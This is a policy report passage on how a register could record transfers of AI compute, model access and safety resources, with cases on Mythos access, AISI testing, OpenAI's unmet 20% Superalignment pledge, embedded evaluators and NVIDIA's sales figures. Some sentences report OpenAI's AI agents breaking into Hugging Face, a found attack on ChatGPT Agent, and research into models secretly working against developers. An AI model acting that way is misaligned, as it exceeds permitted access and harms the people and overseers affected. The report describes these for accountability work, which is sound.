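Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved users partly because they could help people attack computer systems. In June 2026 the American cyber defence agency, CISA, received full access to an early version, Mythos Preview. About a week later the White House still had not set clear rules for how CISA should use it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. A record made on the day CISA received access would have had to list the permitted purposes as "not yet decided".

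On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had responded by disabling both models for every customer. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that access was back by 1 July and that the Commerce Department never explained the restrictions. Users lost access for nearly three weeks because of a government order, so the field for the right of withdrawal should name any government that can order a suspension, as well as the developer. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones, which gives recipients another reason to want this information on record.

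In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to Britain's AISI for testing. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would not get either company's next model. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold the models back pending an American review. By mid-October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

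Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, and the institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A register that recorded only who had access at the end of the year would miss this episode. Unless an agreement names model versions in advance, outsiders can't tell whether withholding one breaks the agreement.

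### Models for a civil service

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the UK government and OpenAI agree to look for ways to use advanced models across government and the private sector, but they don't specify a model, a number of accounts, a price or a starting date. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, which is similarly tentative, the company and Google Cloud "will explore" a "Gemini for Government" offer. Neither plan is a transfer yet, because signing the memorandums didn't give anyone access.

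British civil servants had access to AI models through Redbox, a tool that summarises documents and drafts text. In 2025 they could choose between OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. Redbox would need three entries in a register, one for each developer. A register built from announcements would have included the memoranda but not Redbox, even though people were using it.

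A report of a deal to supply a whole population with model access would need to give both the amount provided and the amount used, such as a million subscriptions and 80,000 active users, as with computing hours.

### Checking what the recipient received

The simplest check is to compare the developer's usage log with the state's. Developers measure use in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. Suppose the developer's log shows that a ministry used 1.6 billion tokens in a month, but the ministry's log shows 1.2 billion. The ministry's log may have left out instructions that its software added to each question, or somebody else may have been using its account. Temporary accounts that close automatically, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside testers, would reduce the risk of somebody else using the account.

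The parties need to make this comparison promptly. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. If a developer deleted its logs after that long, nobody could use them to check a yearly report. Both sides could instead sign monthly totals, which would also avoid storing conversations for years. But matching totals don't show who typed the questions. They also can't prove which model answered, because the ministry sees only the name the developer's server returns.

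Test queries can help to establish which model answered. A developer might save money by quietly substituting a smaller model, so the ministry sends a fixed set of questions and compares the results with those of the declared version. Suppose the declared version gets 80% of the questions right and the substitute gets 75%. If the ministry accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference, the number of questions it must put to each model is roughly:

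(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the statistical standards for those two risks. If the substitute scored 60%, about 80 questions would be enough, but if it scored 79%, the ministry would need about 25,500.

This test requires a genuine copy of the declared version for comparison, and with a closed model only the developer has one. Two recipients could compare their results, but that would fail if both had received the same substitute. A dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and send only those to the declared version, so testers should mix them with ordinary work and change them often. Even a good match on general questions can't show that the safeguards are as declared. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, might score the same on school mathematics and differ only on the dangerous requests that Fable 5 refuses.

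When the recipient holds the weights, a cryptographic fingerprint identifies the model version much more exactly. The fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from the weights file, and changing even one weight changes the code. The developer registers the code for each version, and the ministry runs the same program on the file it received. If the codes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

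But a fingerprint can't show how many copies of the model exist, or whether the ministry runs it with the agreed filters. A harmless change, such as compressing the weights to fit on cheaper chips, also changes the fingerprint. And a ministry with only remote access never sees the file, so it would have to trust the developer about which model is running, unless the hardware could prove it.

### Is access too fluid to count?

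A developer can replace a model or tighten its safeguards overnight, and customers may not notice, whereas a chip stays the same after delivery. After the June suspension, the National Law Review advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings to see whether their systems still called the suspended models. A yearly figure for "access" may look meaningless if customers have to search their own software to learn which model they use.

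Developers already record much of the access they provide. They bill by the token, limit how much each account can use, and approve the users of restricted models one by one. A register could reuse these records, though they are much more useful for tracking named customers than the individuals behind them. In June, for example, Anthropic disabled its models for everyone instead of trying to separate users by nationality. An entry should therefore name the ministry or company that holds the contract, not every person who uses the model.

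An access register could keep up with frequent new versions by referring to national lists of advanced models instead of describing each model again. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes such lists, in which developers would group related versions into families and confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Access itself needs more frequent reporting, because a suspension could begin and end between two updates. The parties should report any change of grade, safeguards or availability when it happens, and total use every month. The register's minimum size can exclude individual subscriptions unless a government buys them in bulk.

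## Recording resources for AI safety

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' models and also runs a research fund that some of the same developers pay into. This money is a safety resource, which is anything provided to make AI systems safer or more secure. Safety resources differ from other resources only in their purpose, so a chip or a salary can't be identified as one without knowing what it is for.

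Grants are the most familiar safety resource. AISI's Alignment Project funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Compute for safety research usually comes as credits. The American company Thinking Machines, for example, offers researchers up to $50,000 of credits on Tinker, its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Developers and institutes also share evaluation tools, such as sets of test questions and the software that runs them.

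States can give security assistance to firms. In 2025 the American testing centre CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI combined the vulnerabilities with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

The remaining kinds of resource are technical knowledge and seconded staff, who work temporarily inside another organisation. The UK government says AISI shares its methods with foreign counterparts through an international network and agreements such as one with Australia.

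### Safety or capability?

The same work can make a model both safer and more capable. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to Stanford researchers who are developing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the researchers want to make the results of training more predictable so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance, which any developer would want.

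A firm can also rename a team or describe an ordinary gift of computing time as safety support without changing the work. Some programmes have mixed aims from the start. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and compute for "AI-powered science and safety", so readers can't tell from its name how much of the support is for safety.

A register could classify a resource by its declared purpose, by its recipient or by its observed use. Suppose a university's computer security group receives $50,000 of Tinker credits for a project that Thinking Machines suggests, making a model better at defending computer systems but not much better at attacking them. The group spends $30,000 on training the model, $12,000 on testing whether it has become more dangerous, and $8,000 on an unrelated speech-recognition project.

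| Rule | Amount counted as safety | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | $50,000 | Includes the speech project |
| Recipient | Nothing, or $50,000 if the group belongs to a safety institute | Ignores what the group did |
| Observed use | $12,000 to $42,000 | Somebody has to judge the training |

Observed use is the best evidence of whether a resource served safety, but it also takes the most work to establish. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the skills a model needs to find and patch flaws can also help attackers. The usage log would show $30,000 of training, but only tests of the finished model could show whether defenders or attackers gained more.

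The most practical approach is to record the resource's declared purpose at the start and later ask the recipient what share it used for safety, for capability and for work that served both. Compute labelled as safety should still count towards other totals. If a firm lends a foreign laboratory 10,000 chips for safety research, all 10,000 should count towards the laboratory's total processing performance, because it could switch them to other work overnight. Firms would also have less reason to mislabel compute if the label brought no exemption.

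### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a correctly labelled gift may not be additional. A resource is additional if the recipient would not have received it without the programme or pledge credited with providing it.

OpenAI made an unusually clear claim about what its contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) would add to the Alignment Project. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money lets the fund support more projects that experts have already vetted, rather than creating a new programme. The fund totals £27 million and has made 60 grants, averaging £450,000 each, so OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of them.

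Whether those 12 are additional depends on what the other funders would have done. If the British government would have made up the difference, OpenAI saved taxpayers money but added no research. OpenAI might also have otherwise given the same sum to other safety researchers. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so a register shouldn't state as fact whether a gift was additional. It could instead record what each giver reports having provided for similar purposes in the previous three years, which would at least show whether a new gift had replaced an old one.

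The Alignment Project's published figures would not yet allow even that comparison. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and Amazon's AWS offered up to £5 million in credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* doesn't make clear whether the £15 million includes the credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* adds that Anthropic was also providing compute, but gives no amount.

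The fund announced another £12 million in February 2026. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft or the other new funders.

The announcement described the £27 million as "available", and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described it as "awarded". Neither word means researchers have received the money. A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026, but by August the institute considered a similar programme unlikely that year.

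### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more GPUs. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

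The pledge did include a baseline (the compute secured by July 2023) and a period, but no quantity or yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The difference is large. If OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips, a number chosen only for illustration, the three readings would give these results:

| Reading | Chips in the first year | Chip-hours over four years |
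|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 10,000 | 350 million |
| 5% in every year | 2,500 | 88 million |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 500 | 88 million |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost none of the promised resources by May 2024 without missing a deadline, although it is hard to see how the team could have used the rest after it was disbanded.

The baseline was also easy to replace. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources for "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This wording covers far more kinds of work than the original, and it may refer to a different stock of chips. If the company had grown to 500,000 chips, 20% of the new total would be 100,000, compared with 10,000 under the 2023 baseline.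 OpenAI could also meet the pledge without moving any chips to new work if it defined safety broadly enough.

The pledge would not have counted as a transfer under the definition used here, because the team was part of OpenAI. A register could still list such promises separately if the firm stated how many chip-hours it would provide each year, what work would count and who would confirm delivery. Employees are in a weak position to confirm delivery. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they spoke openly.

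Newer pledges have similar gaps. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Giving a sum and a period is a better start than giving a percentage, but "AI safety" could cover most of what a careful developer does anyway.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

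In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company to examine its models and safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to give them access similar to an employee's.

In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

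Anthropic has since given one evaluator much of what it promised. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's publications but can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

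OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged their access to be far less than an employee's.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model design |
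| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer; six people for four months | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
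| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. OpenAI counts the agreements towards its commitments under a White House accord that leading AI firms signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which requires independent assessments, but still fall short of what Altman promised.

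Staff time is easy to record. Apollo's six people would provide 24 person-months if they all worked full-time. By comparison, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, or at most 18 person-days, investigating how its AI agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. But time alone is a poor measure of quality. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

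METR's publications also show why additionality is hard to establish. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's latest risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after the September pledge, but it had already published similar reviews in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. The new reviews might have appeared without the pledge, so it would be wrong to count them as additional. The pledge is more likely to have led to deeper access than to more reviews.

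An entry for an embedded evaluator should record both the access the company provides and the labour the evaluator provides. It should also name anyone who pays the evaluator. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but has received model access and tokens from several developers. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Readers need to know this to judge how independent Accenture's findings are.

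### Lessons from nuclear assistance

The United States had the same difficulty measuring safety assistance when it helped the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Congress began funding this work in 1991 through a programme usually called Nunn–Lugar, after the two senators who sponsored it. The programme published its spending and a running count of results, including missiles and submarines destroyed and more than 7,500 strategic nuclear warheads deactivated.

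These counts were far more informative than a budget, since American officials could watch workers cut up a missile. But a warhead counted as "deactivated" once Russia had removed it from its missile or bomber, even if Russia hadn't destroyed it. The United States also paid for a plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals. When it was completed in 2003, the two governments still hadn't agreed how Americans would check what Russia put inside. It was also uncertain how much the aid achieved that Russia wouldn't have done anyway, because arms treaties already required Russia to eliminate many of the missiles, though it might have struggled to pay for the work.

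For AI, the closest equivalent to a destroyed missile is probably a repaired security flaw. A register could record that CAISI found two vulnerabilities, that OpenAI confirmed them, and when a retest showed the attack no longer worked. Money, staff time and computing hours can also be checked against bank records, attendance records and usage logs.

Knowledge is much harder to track. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether states share nuclear safety technology with rivals depends on the technology's complexity as well as on politics. Experts can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex system requires them to work together for a long time, which takes trust and may expose secrets about nuclear weapons.

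In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. After the Cold War, American and Russian laboratories cooperated for years on protecting nuclear material. But the United States did not give coded locks to China in the 1990s, or to Pakistan after 2001, although it gave Pakistan other security equipment and training. Some Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden off switch, much as Chinese regulators now worry about location features in NVIDIA's chips.

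In AI safety, a state can send a rival a published test and record which version it sent. Teaching the rival's staff to design good tests may take months of joint work and could reveal weaknesses in the teaching state's models. A register can record the documents shared and the days spent together, but not what the staff learned. States would learn more by asking, a year later, whether the recipient's staff had evaluated a new model without help.

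No comparable test exists for how much risk was reduced. If a model causes no disaster after a year of safety research, the research may have prevented one, or the model might not have caused one anyway.

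## Why firms report differently from states

No rule required OpenAI to publish how much of the promised compute its Superalignment team received. A government that broke a similar promise to another government might not have to admit it either, but it would face different pressures, mostly from allies, rivals and treaty partners. Whoever runs a register of reports from firms and governments should expect the two to leave out different things.

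### What each stands to gain or lose

Governments report gifts partly because they want the credit. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares benefit-sharing to foreign aid, as another way for states, mainly the United States and China, to compete for soft power. If the US government gave Kenya 1,000 chips, it would want Kenyans, and probably China, to know. Filing reports also keeps a government in good standing under a treaty and makes it easier to criticise others that don't file.

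Governments stay silent mainly to protect secrets. A report may show rivals how much compute a government's armed forces could use, or embarrass an ally that wanted a deal kept private. States also tend to face little penalty for staying silent, since treaties such as the Arms Trade Treaty don't fine them for failing to report.

A firm has more to weigh up than a state when deciding what to report. Suppose a cloud firm rents 2,000 GPUs to Vietnam's finance ministry. News of the deal could attract other ministries as customers and raise the firm's share price. But a competitor that learned the price could undercut it, and the contract may forbid any disclosure. Tax can also influence the value a firm reports. A high value increases the tax deduction a firm can claim for a gift, where one is allowed, while a low value reduces the customs duty on imported servers.

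Firms can also be sued over what they publish. In its accounts for the quarter to July 2025, NVIDIA listed lawsuits in which shareholders accused its managers of making misleading statements about distributors' inventories and the effect of cryptocurrency mining on demand for its GPUs. The risk of being sued discourages false statements, but it also encourages firms to publish no more than the law requires.

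Similarly, the threat of losing export licences makes a chip supplier careful about what it tells BIS, but gives it no reason to inform Malaysia or an international register.

### Gifts look too big and awkward sales too small

Whether a report overstates or understates a transfer depends more on the kind of transfer than on who reports it. Reported values for gifts and pledges tend to be too high. Donor governments have exaggerated their climate finance, and a cloud firm can value the same 720,000 chip-hours at $2 million using market rent or $8 million using its list price.

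The parties to a restricted or embarrassing sale are tempted to understate the amount or leave out the deal. Neither Russia nor Belarus reported their 2017 tank deal, and smugglers have allegedly falsified the destination of servers bound for China. Entries for ordinary sales are probably the most accurate, because the seller has to send an invoice and the buyer has to pay it.

A gift may also lead to a sale that the firm is less eager to publicise. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, worries that a UN fund relying on free compute, models and training from dominant technology firms would make poorer countries more dependent on them. A firm that would gladly report giving a ministry two years of free computing might be less keen to report the expensive contract the ministry then signed because its software worked only on that firm's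 cloud.

These errors can cancel out in a total. A firm might report a gift of 10 million chip-hours when it delivered only 6 million, and hide a sale of 4 million to someone else. Its total of 10 million would be correct, but the gift would be overstated and the sale missing. Reducing every report by a standard percentage wouldn't fix this, because it would make understated sales even less accurate.

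### Why silence looks bad, and why firms stay silent anyway

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm with good news loses by keeping quiet. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* are about sellers who know more than their customers, but the argument also applies to promises of compute.

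Suppose five cloud firms each promised a million free chip-hours and delivered 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Outsiders know these five figures but not which firm each belongs to. If no firm publishes its figure, outsiders will assume the average, 60%, for each. The firms that delivered 100% and 80% gain by publishing. Outsiders will then assume 40% for each of the other three, so the firm that delivered 60% publishes too. The last two average 30%, so the firm that delivered 40% also publishes. Outsiders can then work out that the last firm delivered 20%, whether or not it publishes.

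Economists call this process unravelling. Firms publish without a law forcing them to, provided that each firm knows its own figure, outsiders know that it does, publishing costs nothing, and a firm can keep quiet but can't lie. Outsiders must also agree on what counts as good news and draw the right conclusion from silence.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) dropped the assumption that publishing is free. In the example, suppose publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 25 percentage points of its delivery rate. The firm that delivered 100% still publishes, because the 75% it is left with is above the average of 60%. The other four then average 50%, so the firm that delivered 80% also publishes and is left with 55%. The remaining three average 40%. Publishing would leave the best of them with only 35%, so it doesn't publish, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the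 firm that delivered 20%.

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped a different assumption, that outsiders know the firm has the information. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of never having measured what it delivered. Silence may now be innocent, so firms with poor figures can hide behind it. If firms that know they delivered 40% or 20% keep quiet, the best estimate for a silent firm is:

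(0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 51%

The 0.5 is the chance that a firm doesn't know its figure, and the 0.2 is the chance that it knows the figure is 40% or 20%. A firm that knows it delivered 60% does better by publishing.

| Share delivered | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 25 points | Firm may not know its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes if it knows |
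| 80% | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes if it knows |
| 60% | Publishes | Silent | Publishes if it knows |
| 40% | Publishes | Silent | Silent |
| 20% | Makes no difference | Silent | Silent |
| Outsiders' estimate for a silent firm | 20% | 40% | 51% |

The assumptions fit some compute transfers much better than others. A cloud firm knows how many hours it provided because it bills for them. Server makers and distributors resell chips, so a chip maker may not know where its chips ended up and can plausibly claim ignorance, as in Dye's model. That excuse is weaker now that American rules require chip sellers to obtain evidence about a data centre's customers.

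Firms usually have something to lose by publishing, because they want to hide prices and customers from competitors. Outsiders also cannot assume that a firm is telling the truth unless the recipient or an inspector can contradict it.

People also disagree about which transfers are good news. Almost everyone would welcome a larger gift of computing time to a university, but a large sale to a Chinese company might please shareholders and alarm American officials. A firm that has to satisfy both may prefer not to report the figure, and outsiders then can't tell whether it is large or small.

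Finally, outsiders have to notice when a firm doesn't report. They will notice if the firm has announced a pledge, but they won't expect a report on a sale they have never heard of. A register could make missing reports visible by listing every public pledge and leaving an entry blank until the firm reports delivery. Even then, a firm may accept the suspicion, as OpenAI did when it left questions about its 20% pledge unanswered.

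Silence from a government is harder to interpret, since many of the states that never file arms reports may simply lack the staff.

### When reporting pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be to change a firm's decision. Let *b* be the firm's benefit from reporting a transfer, *c* its cost, *p* the chance that someone discovers an unreported transfer, and *F* the penalty if they do. The firm reports if:

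b + p × F > c

The expected penalty, p × F, is on the same side as the benefit because the firm avoids it by reporting. Suppose that a report brings $0.2 million worth of good publicity but costs $2 million, mostly in business lost to competitors, and that the penalty is $10 million. The firm reports only if:

p > (2 − 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.18

The chance of detection must therefore exceed 18% for the firm to report. If the penalty were only $1 million, the firm would not report even if it were certain to be caught, because the penalty would cost less than reporting.

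A register could also change the result without raising the penalty, by keeping the price and the customer's name confidential. This might reduce the cost of reporting from $2 million to $0.5 million, which would lower the necessary chance of detection from 18% to 3%. For a small body that can't afford many inspections, confidentiality may achieve more than tougher enforcement.

Repeated sales also increase the risk for a firm that stays silent. Suppose each hidden sale has a 5% chance of discovery, and discovering one leads investigators to all the others. For a single sale, that chance is far too low to make reporting worthwhile. If a firm hides four sales, the chance that investigators find them rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, which is just enough.

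All these numbers are invented, and real firms can only guess at them. A fixed penalty would also affect firms very differently. NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, so a $10 million fine would equal less than 14 minutes' revenue. The same fine would worry a small cloud firm far more. For the largest suppliers, losing an export licence or a public contract would be a more serious threat than a fine. For governments, *F* is usually close to zero, and they report if they see enough benefit in doing so.

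The same reasoning applies to exaggeration. If overstating a gift brings publicity worth $0.5 million and the penalty is $1 million, the firm has a reason to exaggerate unless its chance of being caught is above 50%. Asking the recipient to confirm the quantity would raise that chance with little effort, unless the recipient also wants to exaggerate.

### NVIDIA's map of its sales

NVIDIA has to publish accounts, and shareholders can sue if those accounts are misleading. Its figures are therefore a good test of how much outsiders can learn about where compute goes from a private supplier's compulsory reports.

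Until 2025, NVIDIA assigned its revenue to countries by the customer's billing address. Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)* gives $23.7 billion for Singapore in the financial year to January 2025, although hardly any of the products went there. By the quarter to July 2025, Singapore's share of revenue had risen from 18% to 22%. NVIDIA said that orders by US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore.

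In the following quarter, NVIDIA began using the location of the customer's headquarters instead. NVIDIA says in *Segment Information* that it believes this gives a better picture of its revenue by geography. It also recalculated earlier figures, so the two methods can be compared for the same three months.

| Quarter to July 2025, $ million | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23,470 | 32,897 |
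| Singapore | 10,156 | No separate figure |
| Taiwan | 8,529 | 8,902 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2,769 | 3,985 |
| Other | 1,819 | 959 |
| Total | 46,743 | 46,743 |

The change from billing to headquarters figures removed Singapore from the table, raised the American share from 50% to 70%, and increased China's figure by 44% without any additional sales. Both versions can be accurate, but a reader who compared one year's billing figures with the next year's headquarters figures would wrongly conclude that Chinese demand had surged.

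Neither method shows where the chips are. Revenue by headquarters is based on the direct customer, which may be a Taiwanese server maker that resells everything. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but it doesn't break down the rest. Revenue from customers with headquarters in China had almost doubled to $7.9 billion by the quarter to July 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). That figure covers all the company's products, so an outsider can't tell how much came from AI chips. It also doesn't show whether those chips went to China or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

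NVIDIA's customer categories can also change. It originally reported $33.8 billion of sales to "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, for the quarter to January 2026. It later moved one company into this category because that company's business model had changed, which raised the figure for the same quarter by about 25%, to $42.2 billion. NVIDIA didn't name that company, or the direct customer that accounted for 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

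NVIDIA designed its billing-address figures for investors, who mainly want to know where demand comes from. A billing address doesn't establish who fills any of the four roles that matter in a register (owner, host, operator and user). Company accounts can help to check whether a supplier's reported totals are plausible, but a register would need its own questions.

### How oil and mining companies report

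The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is the best-known attempt to make private firms and governments report the same transfers. In 2001 the oil company BP promised to publish its payments to Angola, and Angola's state oil company threatened to cancel BP's contracts. Campaigners wanted every company to publish, so that no government could punish one for publishing alone. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced the initiative in 2002, and more than 50 countries now take part.

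In each country, a group of officials, companies and civil society organisations decides which payments to cover and sets a minimum size. Companies report the taxes, royalties and fees they paid, and government agencies report what they received. An independent administrator, often an accounting firm, compares the reports, asks both sides about any differences and publishes the results. EITI (2024) lists procedures for checking the data that these national groups can choose from, so that they can take account of their country's existing audits.

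The administrator needs access to confidential records. In Britain, companies sign waivers that let the tax office give their details to the administrator, as UK EITI's *EITI Reporting Templates and Guidance for companies* explains. Cloud customers could sign similar waivers letting a register's staff see their usage without publishing it.

Britain's report on payments in 2023 shows how well reconciliation can work. According to UK EITI (2024), 36 oil and gas companies and 13 mining and quarrying companies took part, accounting for 98.92% of the payments in scope. The reporting threshold was £86,000 a year for each type of payment. The tax office and two public bodies that manage Crown land and seabed reported what they received. After the administrator followed up discrepancies, the two sides' totals, each about £7.57 billion, differed by £215.

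The arms reports did far worse, with only 25% of relevant export entries matching. Payments are easier to match because they leave bank records and both sides use the same tax categories. The £215 remained after corrections, so it doesn't show how accurate the original reports were. UK EITI had to revise the published report after a company submitted an important return late. The administrator's persistence probably mattered as much as honest reporting.

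The results are less impressive elsewhere. In Guyana, the exercise covered 99.6% of oil and gas receipts in 2021 but only 69.6% of mining receipts, according to Stabroek News (2024). Administrators can't always compel replies to their questions. Mozambique's report for 2017 and 2018 left discrepancies unexplained because neither the companies nor the tax authority sent clarifications in time, as Club of Mozambique reported.

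Reporting also takes considerable work. allAfrica's *Neiti Says 198 Oil, Mining Firms, Govt Agencies Have Opened Books* puts the number of companies in Nigeria's exercise for 2022 and 2023 at 190. According to a UK EITI meeting note, the accountants who worked on Britain's reports counted 165 provisions in the 2023 version of the initiative's rules, of which 92 were requirements. Where comparison isn't feasible, the rules allow a country to publish one side's figures with an explanation, an option UK EITI (2025) considered for fines and penalties. A compute register could do the same for transfers to a recipient that lacks the staff to report, as long as it marked them as unconfirmed.

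There is less evidence that this reporting improves government. EITI's 2024 progress report describes encouraging progress against corruption and in collecting revenue, but EITI is assessing its own scheme. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, studied the first 16 countries to comply with the scheme. On most measures of governance and development, these countries did no better than before or than other countries. Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues (2017), in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, however, found that membership offered some protection against the rise in corruption that mineral wealth tends to bring.

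These studies can't easily separate the effect of membership from existing differences between governments that choose to join and those that don't. The safer conclusion is that the scheme can produce reliable figures on official payments, but doesn't guarantee better government.

Official payment figures also leave out bribes. Glencore's *Environmental & Social Information* (2024) puts the mining company's taxes, royalties and other payments to governments at $12.7 billion. In 2022, Glencore pleaded guilty to bribing officials in several countries. A comparison of tax payments would not have revealed those bribes, because neither side would have declared them.

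Comparing the two parties' reports would be easy for a gift of compute to a ministry. If the cloud firm reported 720,000 chip-hours and the ministry 690,000, an administrator could ask for the service logs and might find that server downtime accounted for the other 30,000. A rental between two private firms would be harder to check, because no government agency has a record of receiving it. The customer would have to file the second report, and its government would need the power to require one.

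### When both sides want the same error

Comparing reports works best when the two sides have opposite motives. An oil company wants recognition for every dollar it pays, while an official who steals some of the money wants the recorded receipts to be lower. But a firm and a minister who have announced a gift of compute together may both want to report a large number, and both sides of a restricted sale may want to leave it out entirely, so their reports can agree and still be wrong.

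Evidence from third parties can expose some of these cases. A chip maker's list of serial numbers could reveal a sale that both the distributor and its customer had hidden, and a meter could show that a widely publicised national cluster had barely run. Rewarding employees who report false entries would also make it riskier for two organisations to keep a shared secret.

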